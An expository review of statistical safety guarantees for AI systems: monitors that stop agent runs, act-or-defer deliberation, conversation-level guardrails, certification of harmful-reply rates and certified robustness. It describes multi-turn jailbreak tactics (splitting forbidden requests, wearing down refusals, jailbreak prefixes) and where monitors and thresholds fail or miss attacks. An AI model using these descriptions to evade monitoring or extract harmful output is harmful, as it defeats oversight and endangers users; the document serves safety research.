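An attacker can do more damage by choosing which questions to target. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and attacked the 10% of questions on which it was least confident. The attacker did not need to know the correct answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, a drop an operator could easily overlook.

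Asking for help did not reliably prevent the resulting errors. Hu and Su tested a policy, proposed by Wang and colleagues in 2026, that acts when the prediction set has one option and asks a human when it has several. On questions where the pressure changed the combined system's first choice from right to wrong, the policy acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time. With Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, it did so 71% of the time. Empty sets showed that the traffic had changed in Li's experiment, but here a set with one wrong answer looks the same as a set with one correct answer.

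Standard corrections for changes in the data don't restore the guarantee, because they address changes in the questions, and here the questions stay the same. A stricter target reduces the damage. With a target of 95%, coverage under pressure was about 86%, and at 99%, the pressure had almost no effect because the sets included nearly every option. Dividing a 10% error budget among 20 steps requires a target of 99.5% at each step. On questions like these, an agent with that target would be hard to mislead, but it would ask for help at almost every step.

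## Can a run be stopped at any step without losing the guarantee?

A monitor that checks a run after every step can stop it early, but each check is another chance to stop a run that would have succeeded. If each check independently has a 5% chance of such a false alarm, the monitor stops 64% of otherwise successful 20-step runs and 92% of otherwise successful 50-step runs.

Most monitors base each check on the whole run so far, so successive checks overlap and false alarms build up more slowly than if the checks were independent. Suppose a monitor marks each step as fine or doubtful, and each step of a run that will succeed has an independent 20% chance of being marked doubtful. After each step, the monitor stops the run if at most 5% of successful runs would have at least that many doubtful marks by then. Each check has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the monitor stops about 11%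 of successful runs over 20 steps, and would stop nearly all of them given enough steps.

Dividing the 5% among the steps would solve this only if the developer knew the maximum number of steps in advance. An anytime-valid test keeps its guarantee at all steps at once, however long the run is.

### Betting that a run will fail

A hypothetical bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the run will fail. The bettor's wealth doubles at every doubtful step and falls by a quarter at every fine one. In a run that will succeed, wealth is multiplied on average by 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1 per step, so the bet is fair. The wealth in such a run is a nonnegative martingale, which means that it never becomes negative and its expected next value always equals its current value.

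Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often such a bettor can reach a given level of wealth. Consider a bettor who stops at 20 units or when the run ends. No stopping rule makes a fair game profitable, so the average final wealth is still 1. If more than 5% of bettors reached 20, the average would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, because wealth is never negative. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. In general, a monitor that stops a run when wealth reaches 1/α stops at most a share α of the runs that would have succeeded.

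The multipliers in this example assume that 40% of steps are doubtful in runs that will fail. A doubtful mark is then twice as likely in a failing run as in a successful one, and a fine mark is 0.75 times as likely. In failing runs, wealth typically grows by about 11% per step and takes around 29 steps to reach 20. If all runs have 20 steps, the monitor stops 45% of the failing ones and only 1.7% of the successful ones. The 1.7% is well below the 5% bound from Ville's inequality because that bound also holds for much longer runs. A lower threshold would therefore be enough to keep the rate under 5% in 20-step runs.

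### Stopping agents that are likely to fail

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to software agents and to models that reason in steps. After each step, a second model, called a verifier, scores the run so far, usually by estimating its chance of success. E-valuator tests the hypothesis that the run will end in a correct answer, and stops the run when the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough.

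The bettor's wealth is now the density ratio, which measures how much more likely the scores so far are in failing runs than in successful ones. This ratio uses the whole sequence of scores, so the scores may depend on one another in any way. Among all valid bets, this one has the highest expected logarithm of wealth in failing runs.

Nobody knows the two densities, but Bayes' rule gives their ratio in terms of simpler quantities:

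density ratio = (odds of failure given the scores so far) × (share of runs that succeed) / (share that fail)

Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the odds of failure with a separate logistic regression for each step, trained on labelled runs. Suppose 60% of an agent's runs succeed, and after step 3 the regression gives a run a 30% chance of success. The run's odds of failure are 0.7/0.3, and multiplying them by the agent's overall odds of success, 0.6/0.4, gives a density ratio of 3.5. The ratio reaches 20 when the run's chance of success falls to 7%, or to 49% for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time.

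A verifier's stated probability therefore can't be used directly as a limit on false alarms, even if it is perfectly calibrated. In an example by Sadhuka and colleagues, a calibrated verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. Stopping every run with a chance below 1% stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

Ville's inequality requires the exact density ratio, and an estimated ratio may not be a fair bet. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from a second set of labelled runs. It records the highest estimated ratio in each successful run and uses one of the largest of these values as the threshold. Ren and colleagues used the same whole-run calibration for robots. A binomial calculation like the one behind the Clopper-Pearson bound determines how far down the ranking the threshold can be.

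To limit false alarms to 5% overall, Sadhuka and colleagues aim for 4.5% and allow a 0.5% chance that the calibration set is misleading. The calibration set must contain at least 116 successful runs; with fewer, the monitor never stops a run. The proof works for any score, including the verifier's raw score, so the guarantee no longer depends on the betting argument. The density ratio is used to catch more failing runs at the same false-alarm limit.

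### False alarms, missed failures and tokens

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems and three of other questions. The agents were two tool-using systems, Aviary and OctoTools, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The verifiers were weak, ranking a successful run above a failing one with a probability of only 0.59 to 0.70, depending on the dataset.

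The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated density ratio, variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier score, stop below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |

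E-valuator stayed within its limit on all six datasets, and it stopped at least as many failing runs as any other method that did so. The variant of Ville's threshold exceeded the limit on four of them, probably because the density ratios were only estimates.

A 40% limit is very loose, since it lets the monitor throw away up to two in five good runs. On the MATH dataset, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have lowered accuracy to about 48%. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. The best result, on one dataset, was 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

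The guarantee limits how many good runs are stopped, but not how many failing runs are missed. On HotpotQA, 22% of failing runs raised no alarm. A run that finishes without an alarm is therefore not certified as correct. Developers who care more about missed failures can limit those instead by swapping the two hypotheses.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 950 of 1,000 runs would succeed, and a monitor stops 5% of those 950 and half of the other 50. It then raises about 48 false alarms and 25 correct ones.

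### Act, continue or defer

A monitor can also look for the moment when an answer is reliable enough to use. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for three language models that discuss a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system either acts on the leading answer or continues the discussion. If it hasn't acted after the fourth round, it defers to a human, which the method assumes is safe.

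The system summarizes the discussion by two numbers, the support for the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up. It then finds the k calibration questions whose discussions looked most similar after the same round, and calculates how often the leading answer was right. It subtracts one margin from that rate for differences between those questions and the current one, and another for chance. It does this for k = 128, 256 and 512, and acts if the highest of the three results is at least 1 − α.

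The user sets a budget β for the probability that the system acts and is wrong, and the method splits it into three parts:

β = δ + α + ε

The first part, δ, covers the chance that any of the estimated lower bounds is too high. There are only 12 bounds, one for each round and value of k, so Wang and colleagues use the union bound instead of a martingale. If all 12 hold, then whenever the system acts, the leading answer is right with probability at least 1 − α among discussions with the same two numbers. ε allows for any warning signs in the full discussion that the two numbers leave out. Adding the three parts gives the guarantee.

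Wang and colleagues set δ to 3% and ε to 2%, but they can't prove that 2% is enough. The margin for differences between questions is also an estimate. Their checks can expose a bad choice, but passing them doesn't prove that the assumptions hold.

The margin for chance makes small budgets unusable. With k = 512, it is 7.7 percentage points, so even if all 512 similar questions were answered correctly, the lower bound would be 92.3%. The system can therefore never act with a budget below about 12.7%. To act with a budget of 10%, it would need about 1,200 similar questions, all answered correctly.

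The table shows the results on six question sets. The second column is the error rate if the system always answers after the last round.

| Questions | Error without abstaining | Budget | Answer rate | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 8% | 33% | 84% | 3.6% |
| ARC | 5% | 22% | 76% | 2.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71% | 6.1% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 28% | 11.1% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53% | 17.5% |
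| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9% | 29.7% |

Every budget is larger than the error rate without abstaining, so a system that always answered would have stayed within all of them. Wang and colleagues chose each budget on training data so that wrong answers would use at most 10% of it. It is therefore unsurprising that their method used only 9–12% of its budget on the first four sets, a result they emphasize.

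Results with a fixed budget of 15% are more informative. On MMLU-Pro, where answering every question would have slightly exceeded the budget, the system answered 30% of questions and was wrong on 0.6% of all questions. On ARC it answered none, although answering every question would have produced errors on only about 5% of them.

Simple confidence thresholds, tuned to give the same answer rates as the method on the first four sets, differed from it in accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. The method's benefit is that it derives the threshold from a stated budget before deployment, which Wang and colleagues present as its purpose.

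### Risk that builds up over a conversation

A conversation can be dangerous even when no single turn looks dangerous. A user can split a forbidden request into harmless questions and combine the answers, or slowly wear down a model's refusals. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation. The paper defines it as a case where every turn scores below the threshold when judged alone, but a score that takes the history into account crosses its own threshold.

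Mishra and colleagues' monitor tracks how far the conversation has drifted from its starting topic, how much sensitive information the model has revealed about each person or organization, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. After every turn, a small neural network called CRA-Net combines these signals with a few others. They tested it on synthetic eight-turn conversations, in which each type of harmful conversation had harmless counterparts on similar topics.

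CRA-Net gave a harmful conversation a higher score than a harmless one 99% of the time. Scoring conversations by their highest single-turn topic drift did so only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations, CRA-Net flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones, while single-turn drift flagged 67%.

This supports scoring whole conversations, but it isn't a strict test of ordinary turn-by-turn filters, because drift is measured from the start of the conversation and so even the single-turn score uses some history. The single-turn score also separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly for two of the three types of attack. Its average was poor because of the third type, in which a user gathers scattered facts about a person. For that type, every harmful conversation scored lower than every harmless one.

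The scores carry no guarantee. Mishra and colleagues state that the mathematical properties they derive "are not detection guarantees". Their "decision certificate" shows which signals triggered an alarm but does not bound the error.

Sadhuka and colleagues' calibration method could add a guarantee against false alarms, because it works for any score. If the threshold is the highest score among 1,000 harmless conversations, with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of new harmless conversations from the same source will exceed it. This guarantee would not limit how many attacks the monitor misses.

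### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

All of these guarantees assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. An update to the agent, harder tasks or a different verifier can break this assumption, and anytime validity doesn't protect against this. In the betting example, suppose the monitor starts marking 30% of steps in successful runs as doubtful, instead of 20%. The bettor's wealth then grows by 12.5% per step on average, even in runs that will succeed. Over 20 steps, the share of successful runs that the monitor stops rises from 1.7% to about 14%, above the 5% limit.

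Sadhuka et al. and Wang et al. both split each dataset at random into calibration and test runs, so their main experiments don't test such changes. Mishra et al. found that these changes can have a large effect. When they trained CRA-Net without the attacks that gather facts about a person, it ranked all of those attacks below every harmless conversation. Paraphrasing the synthetic conversations and retraining lowered its ranking accuracy from 99% to 83%.

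A threshold can fail even when the ranking still works. On attacks written by people, CRA-Net ranked a harmful conversation above an ordinary one 92% of the time, but the threshold set to catch 90% of synthetic attacks caught only 21% of the human-written ones.

A variant of CRA-Net, trained to ignore differences between types of attack, had the opposite problem. At a threshold of 0.476 it flagged every ordinary chat, and at 0.492 it flagged none. A shift of less than 0.02 in the scores could therefore turn a monitor with no false alarms into one that stops everybody. (Mishra and colleagues also report that the higher threshold caught 100% of attacks and the lower one 90%, which is impossible on the same conversations.)

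Operators may not notice that false alarms have become more common, because they never learn whether a stopped run would have succeeded. The same missing feedback misled the learner of Cortes and colleagues when it abstained. An operator could let a random tenth of the flagged runs finish, where that is safe, and count how many succeed. Martingales can also help detect the underlying change in the data. Sadhuka and colleagues cite work by Vovk and colleagues that monitors deployed AI systems this way, using a bettor who wagers that new data no longer resemble the old.

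## What can be certified about conversations drawn at random?

Before releasing a system, a developer can define a probability distribution over conversations, draw independent samples from it, run the model on each, and count the conversations with a harmful reply. From that count, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper confidence bound on the probability that a new conversation from the same distribution will contain a harmful reply.

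Each conversation counts as one trial, so its turns may depend on one another. The interval depends only on how many conversations the tester draws and how many of them go wrong. It doesn't depend on the number of possible conversations, which is about 9 billion for five turns drawn without repeats from 100 questions.

### Random walks through related questions

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied this method in a framework called C3LLM. They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public test collection, with 28 on chemical or biological harm and 40 on cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote related but less harmful questions, and Wang and colleagues kept 100.

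The 100 questions form a graph. Software represents the meaning of each question as a vector, and two questions are neighbours if the similarity of their vectors is between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower limit keeps neighbours on related subjects, and the upper one excludes near-duplicates.

A conversation is a random sequence of five questions. The sequence is a Markov process whose state consists of the current question and the set of questions already used. Wang and colleagues define four distributions:

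- **Random with prefixes:** Each question is any unused one, whether or not it is a neighbour. With a probability of 20%, a text designed to weaken the model's safeguards precedes it, so about 67% of conversations contain at least one such text.
- **Related:** The process picks the last question at random and works backwards from neighbour to neighbour.
- **Related, harmful ending:** The process is the same, but the last question must be similar to the harmful goal.
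- **Adaptive:** After an answer, neighbours closer to the goal get 2.5 times the weight of the others. After a refusal, the neighbours further from the goal get the extra weight.

The adaptive questions depend on the model's replies, but each conversation starts afresh, so the conversations are still independent.

For each goal and distribution, Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether any reply revealed the information specified in the goal. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the probability of a harmful reply in the cybercrime conversations. Each entry gives the median lower and upper limits over the 40 goals.

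| Model | Random with prefixes | Related | Related, harmful ending | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

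The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones. Most did better on chemical and biological goals, where Claude's median interval was 0.1% to 10.6% for all four distributions, but DeepSeek's was still 55% to 82% with prefixes.

Wang and colleagues attribute Nova Premier's low figures largely to built-in filters that often block its output. A model that refused every question would get an interval of 0% to 7.1%, the best result possible with 50 conversations. C3LLM doesn't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, so a model with a low figure may also refuse many of those.

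The 95% confidence applies to each interval separately, so on average up to two of the 40 intervals behind each entry will miss the true rate. To have 95% confidence that all 40 are correct, a tester could divide the allowed 5% chance of error among them, which would raise the best possible upper limit from 7.1% to 13.7%.

### Does the conversation itself make models less safe?

Wang and colleagues also asked the models each question separately. For Mistral Large, in 151 of the 160 combinations of a cybercrime goal and a distribution, the certified lower limit for conversations was more than five percentage points above the share of separate questions that got a harmful answer.

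Much of this difference could arise because a conversation gives the model five chances to fail. If the model gave harmful answers to 10% of separate questions, independently of one another, 41% of five-question conversations would contain at least one harmful answer even if context had no effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates are not directly comparable. When they used fixed five-question conversations as the baseline, the lower limit was more than five points higher in only 38 of the 160 combinations.

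Individual conversations give more direct evidence that context matters. Some models refused a question on its own but answered it after several others, even if those were not directly related to it. In other cases, earlier turns made clear what a vague question was about, and the model gave a more specific and more harmful answer.

### From test conversations to real ones

A high lower bound reveals a weakness even if no ordinary user behaves like the random process. If at least 72% of such conversations produce a harmful reply, anyone who wants one can follow the same procedure.

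An upper bound supports a claim of safety only if the test conversations represent the real ones. If no conversation is more than ten times as likely among real users as in the test, the real rate of harm is at most ten times the test rate, so an upper bound of 7.1% becomes 71%. Even this weak limit fails once users ask questions that are not among the 100, because those conversations have zero probability in the test. The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker, who searches for a conversation that works instead of drawing one at random.

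The choice of distribution also affects how models compare. With random questions and prefixes, Llama's interval for cybercrime was 37–66% and gpt-oss's was 9–31%. With adaptive questions, the two intervals were nearly the same. A developer who used only the first distribution would conclude that gpt-oss was much safer.

### Writing the test as a program

An error in the code that draws the conversations can invalidate a certificate without anyone noticing. To reduce this risk, *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for such tests. A Lumos program describes how to build one random prompt or conversation from a graph and ends with a condition to check, such as whether every reply was safe. Lumos runs the program as many times as the tester requests, always from the same starting state, and passes the results to a statistical method such as Clopper-Pearson.

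One example encodes a three-turn version of the related-questions test. The program draws a question, then a neighbour of that question, then an unused neighbour of the second question. It sends each question to the model together with the conversation so far, and the run counts as safe only if the judge accepts all three replies. Making the test adaptive mainly requires changing the rule for drawing the next question.

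Lumos makes its own random draws independent, but it can't control outside software. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that the judge and other external tools carry nothing over between runs and behave the same way throughout the test. A service that reuses stored replies breaks the first condition, and a provider that updates a model during the test breaks the second.

Chaudhary and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write programs for six kinds of test, in both Lumos and Python. After refining their descriptions of the tests up to three times, they judged all the Lumos programs correct. The Python programs were about twice as long, and the researchers found it hard to tell whether they were correct. Six kinds of test are too few to show how reliably a model can write certification code, and a person still has to check that a program tests the intended property.

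### When the judge is wrong

A certificate of this kind limits how often the judge flags a conversation, which may differ from how often a conversation is harmful. Let p be the true rate of harmful conversations, f the share of harmless conversations that the judge flags, and m the share of harmful ones that it misses. The rate of flagged conversations is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

A lower bound can be too high if GPT-4o flags harmless replies as harmful. Wang and colleagues don't report checking its verdicts against human labels. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, independently of one another, it would flag 9.6% of harmless five-turn conversations. Correcting for this would reduce the lower bound for Claude in the adaptive cybercrime test from 19.5% to about 11%.

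When the judge misses harmful conversations, the upper bound on their rate is too low. If it misses half of them, an upper bound of 7.1% on the rate of flagged conversations means the true rate of harmful ones could be as high as 14.2%. A tester can measure the miss rate on conversations people have labelled harmful, but these must resemble the harmful conversations the test would produce.

The criterion for a correct answer can also be questionable. In one Lumos test, Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated driving scenes to Qwen2-VL, a model that interprets images, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear, so only "yes" counted as correct. The 95% interval for the rate of correct answers was 78–88% in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain. Chaudhary and colleagues call the result in rain a critical safety risk, but in the example they show, the model advised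 against turning because visibility was poor. The certificate shows that the model rarely gave the expected answer in rain, but it doesn't show that the model's answers were dangerous.

### Three million conversations without a failure

Fifty conversations are enough to expose a harm that occurs in half of them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a million is harmful, a tester needs about three million conversations without a harmful one, or 15 million replies at five turns each. If the tester plans to allow one harmful conversation, the test needs about 4.7 million conversations.

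Even a system that is safe enough can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million conversations without a failure.

Judge errors also matter more when harm is rare. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms in this test. People could review those, but they still wouldn't find the harms the judge missed. If the judge misses 90% of harmful conversations, finding no harm in the test limits the true rate only to ten in a million.

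### Sampling from an unsafe copy

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one particular question, when such answers are rare.

They first showed that testing one answer per question can miss most of the questions that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five open-weight models the 313 questions of StrongREJECT. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

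To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity so that it refuses less often. They draw answers from this version and correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer x:

weight of x = (probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the unsafe version)

Importance sampling estimates the original model's probability of harm by dividing the total weight of the harmful answers by the number of samples. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, and each has a weight of 1/1,000. Their total weight is 0.05, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would most likely include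 no harmful answer.

In the experiments, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out questions for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest harms.

The estimates are correct on average, but they aren't certified bounds. Suppose the original model also gives a second harmful answer once in 10,000 times, but the unsafe version gives it only once in 100,000. A sample of 500 then has a 99.5% chance of missing the second answer. When that happens, the estimate is about half the true rate, and the tester can't tell from the sample that anything is missing. If the sample does include the second answer, its weight of 10 makes the estimate about 100 times too high.

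Small changes in wording can also matter more than the precision of the estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each question 25 times without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one question, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

Estimates of harm probability for many questions can help predict the worst case among new ones. If 1% of questions have a harm probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new questions exceeds it is 63%. Angell and colleagues used estimates from 30% of their reworded questions to accurately predict such risks for the other 70%. However, they split the questions at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both parts, which makes prediction easier than it would be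 for questions on new subjects.

### Adding up the harmful answers

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound that holds with certainty instead of at some confidence level. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its answers to a fixed prompt form a tree. An answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path.

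Their algorithm searches this tree for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. If it finds two different harmful answers with probabilities of 2 and 3 in 10 million, the probability of harm must be at least 5 in 10 million. The algorithm explores branches that are likely or whose internal representation resembles that of harmful answers. If these criteria choose branches poorly, the bound is weaker but still correct, provided that the judge is right. The method also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, so the algorithm can count a whole branch at once.

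In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, the judge was a list of forbidden terms. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and gave a 95% interval of 0% to 5.2%. The tree search raised the lower limit to about 4 in 10 million, which disproves any claim that the probability of a harmful answer is below one in 10 million. The upper limit is still more than 100,000 times the lower one.

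Nazeri and colleagues take their upper limits from ordinary sampling, so their method doesn't reduce the number of clean samples needed to certify that a harm is rare. In principle, a search could also give an upper limit by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. To certify a limit of one in a million this way, it would have to find harmless answers that account for 99.9999% of the probability.

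Chaudhary and colleagues connected Lumos to Beaver, a program that computes both lower and upper limits for a single prompt. They used the combination to test whether models would keep email addresses private, with 50 random prompts in each of ten tests. For Llama-3.2-3B, the combined lower and upper limits on the probability of keeping an address private averaged 39% and 90%, a range far too wide to certify rare harms.

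### From one answer to many turns

Angell et al. and Nazeri et al. tested their methods only on answers to single prompts. Both methods also need the model's token probabilities and internal activity, whereas C3LLM needs only the model's replies.

Angell and colleagues outline an extension to conversations in which a simulated user writes each new message and the weights from all the turns are multiplied. The result would depend on how well the simulated user represents real ones, and multiplying the weights could make the estimates very unstable. Suppose the weights at each turn are independent, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Their product still has an average of 1, but its standard deviation is 5.6 after five turns and about 1,000 after 20. A few conversations with enormous weights would largely determine the estimate, so a 20-turn test could again require millions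 of samples.

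## What can be certified against the worst attacker within a limit?

C3LLM's bounds apply only to conversations drawn at random. A certificate against attackers has to hold for any input they choose, however rare it is among ordinary inputs. The certificates in this section assume a limit on how far the attacker can change an input, and they hold for every change within that limit.

### Adding noise to one image

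Attackers can often make an image classifier give the wrong label by changing the pixels so slightly that people don't notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves an exact guarantee for a defence that works with any classifier. The defence classifies many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and returns the most common label.

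The size of an attacker's perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the pixels. Suppose there are two labels, and the classifier gives one of them to a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.64 if p is 90% and 1.16 if p is 99%.

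The proof identifies the classifier most vulnerable to a given perturbation among all those that give the label to 90% of the noisy copies. An argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, shows that this classifier's boundary between the labels is a flat surface at right angles to the perturbation. The boundary must lie 1.28σ from the original image to leave 90% of the copies on one side. A shorter perturbation doesn't reach it, so more than half of the copies still get the same label. The limit can't be raised without knowing more about the real classifier, because it might be this worst case.

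On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smoothed network with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly without an attack and was certifiably correct on 49% under any perturbation of size up to 0.5. The network that did best for perturbations of size up to 3 was correct on 44% of images without an attack and certifiably correct on 12% under perturbations up to that size. A perturbation of size 1 can turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the full range.

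### An attacker who sees the first action

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act, for instance in a video game. An attacker may tamper with the agent's observations at every step. If the attacker fixes all the perturbations in advance, the whole sequence of observations is like one long image, so the theorem for single images applies.

This argument fails against an adaptive attacker. The agent's first action can reveal something about the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use that to choose the second perturbation. The shift in the second observation then depends on the noise in the first, so the noisy observations no longer follow the distribution the theorem requires, which is a Gaussian around a fixed point.

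Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the same formula holds anyway. Their agent adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on the result. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, which limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and may save it for the moments that matter most. If some outcome, such as winning, has probability p without an attacker, its probability under any attack within the budget is at least

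Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

An agent that wins 95% of games with noise but no attacker is guaranteed to win at least 74% against any attacker whose limit B equals σ, and at least 36% if B is 2σ.

The proof first shows that the attacker gains nothing by choosing at random, since at least one of its options is as harmful as their average. It then works backwards from the last step. Once the earlier steps are fixed, the last two perturbations shift ordinary Gaussian noise, and the worst damage depends only on the combined size of the shift. The attacker could therefore do the same damage by making the whole shift in the earlier of the two steps. Repeating this argument moves the entire budget to the first step, where there is no earlier noise to react to.

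The outcome can be any event that depends on the whole episode, so this is a trajectory-level guarantee. Previous methods certified each action separately, and Kumar and colleagues point out that such methods give no useful bound on total reward if even one action might change. Yet in Pong, an agent can make a wrong move while the ball is far away and still return it.

The number of steps still matters because the budget an attacker needs grows with it. Shifting every observation by 0.1σ takes a budget of σ for 100 steps, 2σ for 400 and 10σ for 10,000. With a budget of 10σ, a win rate of 95% guarantees practically nothing.

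### Where the guarantee runs out

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on two Atari games, Pong and Freeway, and two simple control tasks. For each certificate, they played 10,000 episodes without an attacker and computed bounds on the average reward at 95% confidence. In one of the control tasks and in a version of Pong that ends at the first goal, the smoothed agent's certified reward was higher than the reward an ordinary agent earned under attack. Their attacks on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificates allow, but the researchers could not tell whether the bounds were loose or the attacks were weak.

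The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has 21 goals. The formula allows for the worst possible game, in which one early perturbation spoils every later reward. In Pong, a goal has little effect on the next round, so an attacker has to perturb more to affect the whole game. The theorem cannot use this fact because it assumes nothing about how the rounds are connected.

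*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a framework for agents that estimate the value of each action, limits the perturbation at every step to ε instead of setting a budget for the episode. If an episode has 100 steps and ε is 0.1σ, one of its bounds guarantees that the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the rewards the noisy agent earns without an attack. For 400 steps, the bound falls to the 2nd percentile.

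The proof in *CROP* treats the perturbations as one fixed sequence, so it does not cover an attacker who reacts. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers that attacker too. Perturbations of at most ε at each of H steps stay within a total budget of ε√H, and putting that budget into the theorem's formula gives the same percentile bound as in *CROP*.

Wu and colleagues also certify single actions by averaging the estimated values over many noisy copies of an observation. For each state, they compute how large a perturbation must be before the agent might switch to its second choice, its third, and so on. If the environment has no randomness, a search can then follow every sequence of actions an attacker could force and report the lowest total reward. This covers adaptive attackers too, but the number of sequences can become very large, reaching about a billion for thirty steps with two possible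 actions each.

The results depended strongly on the game. In Freeway, the certified minimum matched the reward under actual attacks over a wide range of perturbations. In Pong, the search certified a reward above zero only for small perturbations. The perturbation needed to change an action in Pong rose and fell regularly as the ball moved back and forth.

Cohen's classifier can abstain when it doesn't assign one label clearly more often than the others across the noisy copies. Wu and colleagues dropped this option because an agent has to keep acting. Their agent takes its preferred action at every step, even when that action has no certificate.

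### A chatbot under attack for k turns

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a limited attacker to conversations with language models. The state is a list of numbers that represents the dialogue so far, and a safety rule classifies each possible state as safe or unsafe. In each turn, the attacker sees the current state and can send any message within a distance ε of a reference message. In the experiments, the limit is usually five single-character edits.

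The k-turn certified robustness is the lowest probability, over all such attackers, that the conversation stays safe for all k turns. It is at least p^k, where p is the lowest probability, over all safe states and permitted messages, that the conversation stays safe for one more turn. If p is 95%, this lower bound is 36% for 20 turns.

Knowing p alone isn't enough to prove a better bound. Liu and colleagues show this with a system that has no memory and is safe on each turn with probability p, whatever the attacker writes. Its k-turn robustness is exactly p^k. They therefore propose two further properties that real chatbots might have.

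### Modes and transitions

The first property divides the safe states into modes, which are regions of similar conversations. In-mode safety is the lowest probability that the next state is safe and in the same mode. Transition safety is the lowest probability that a turn leading to another mode is safe. The new bound multiplies the in-mode safety of each turn within a mode by the transition safety of each change of mode, using the route through the modes that gives the lowest product. If modes overlap, it also divides by the largest number of modes that share a state.

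In the paper's example, a conversation has 20 turns, three of which are transitions. In-mode safety is 98%, transition safety is 70% and p is 90%. The new bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or 24%, twice the 12% that p^20 gives.

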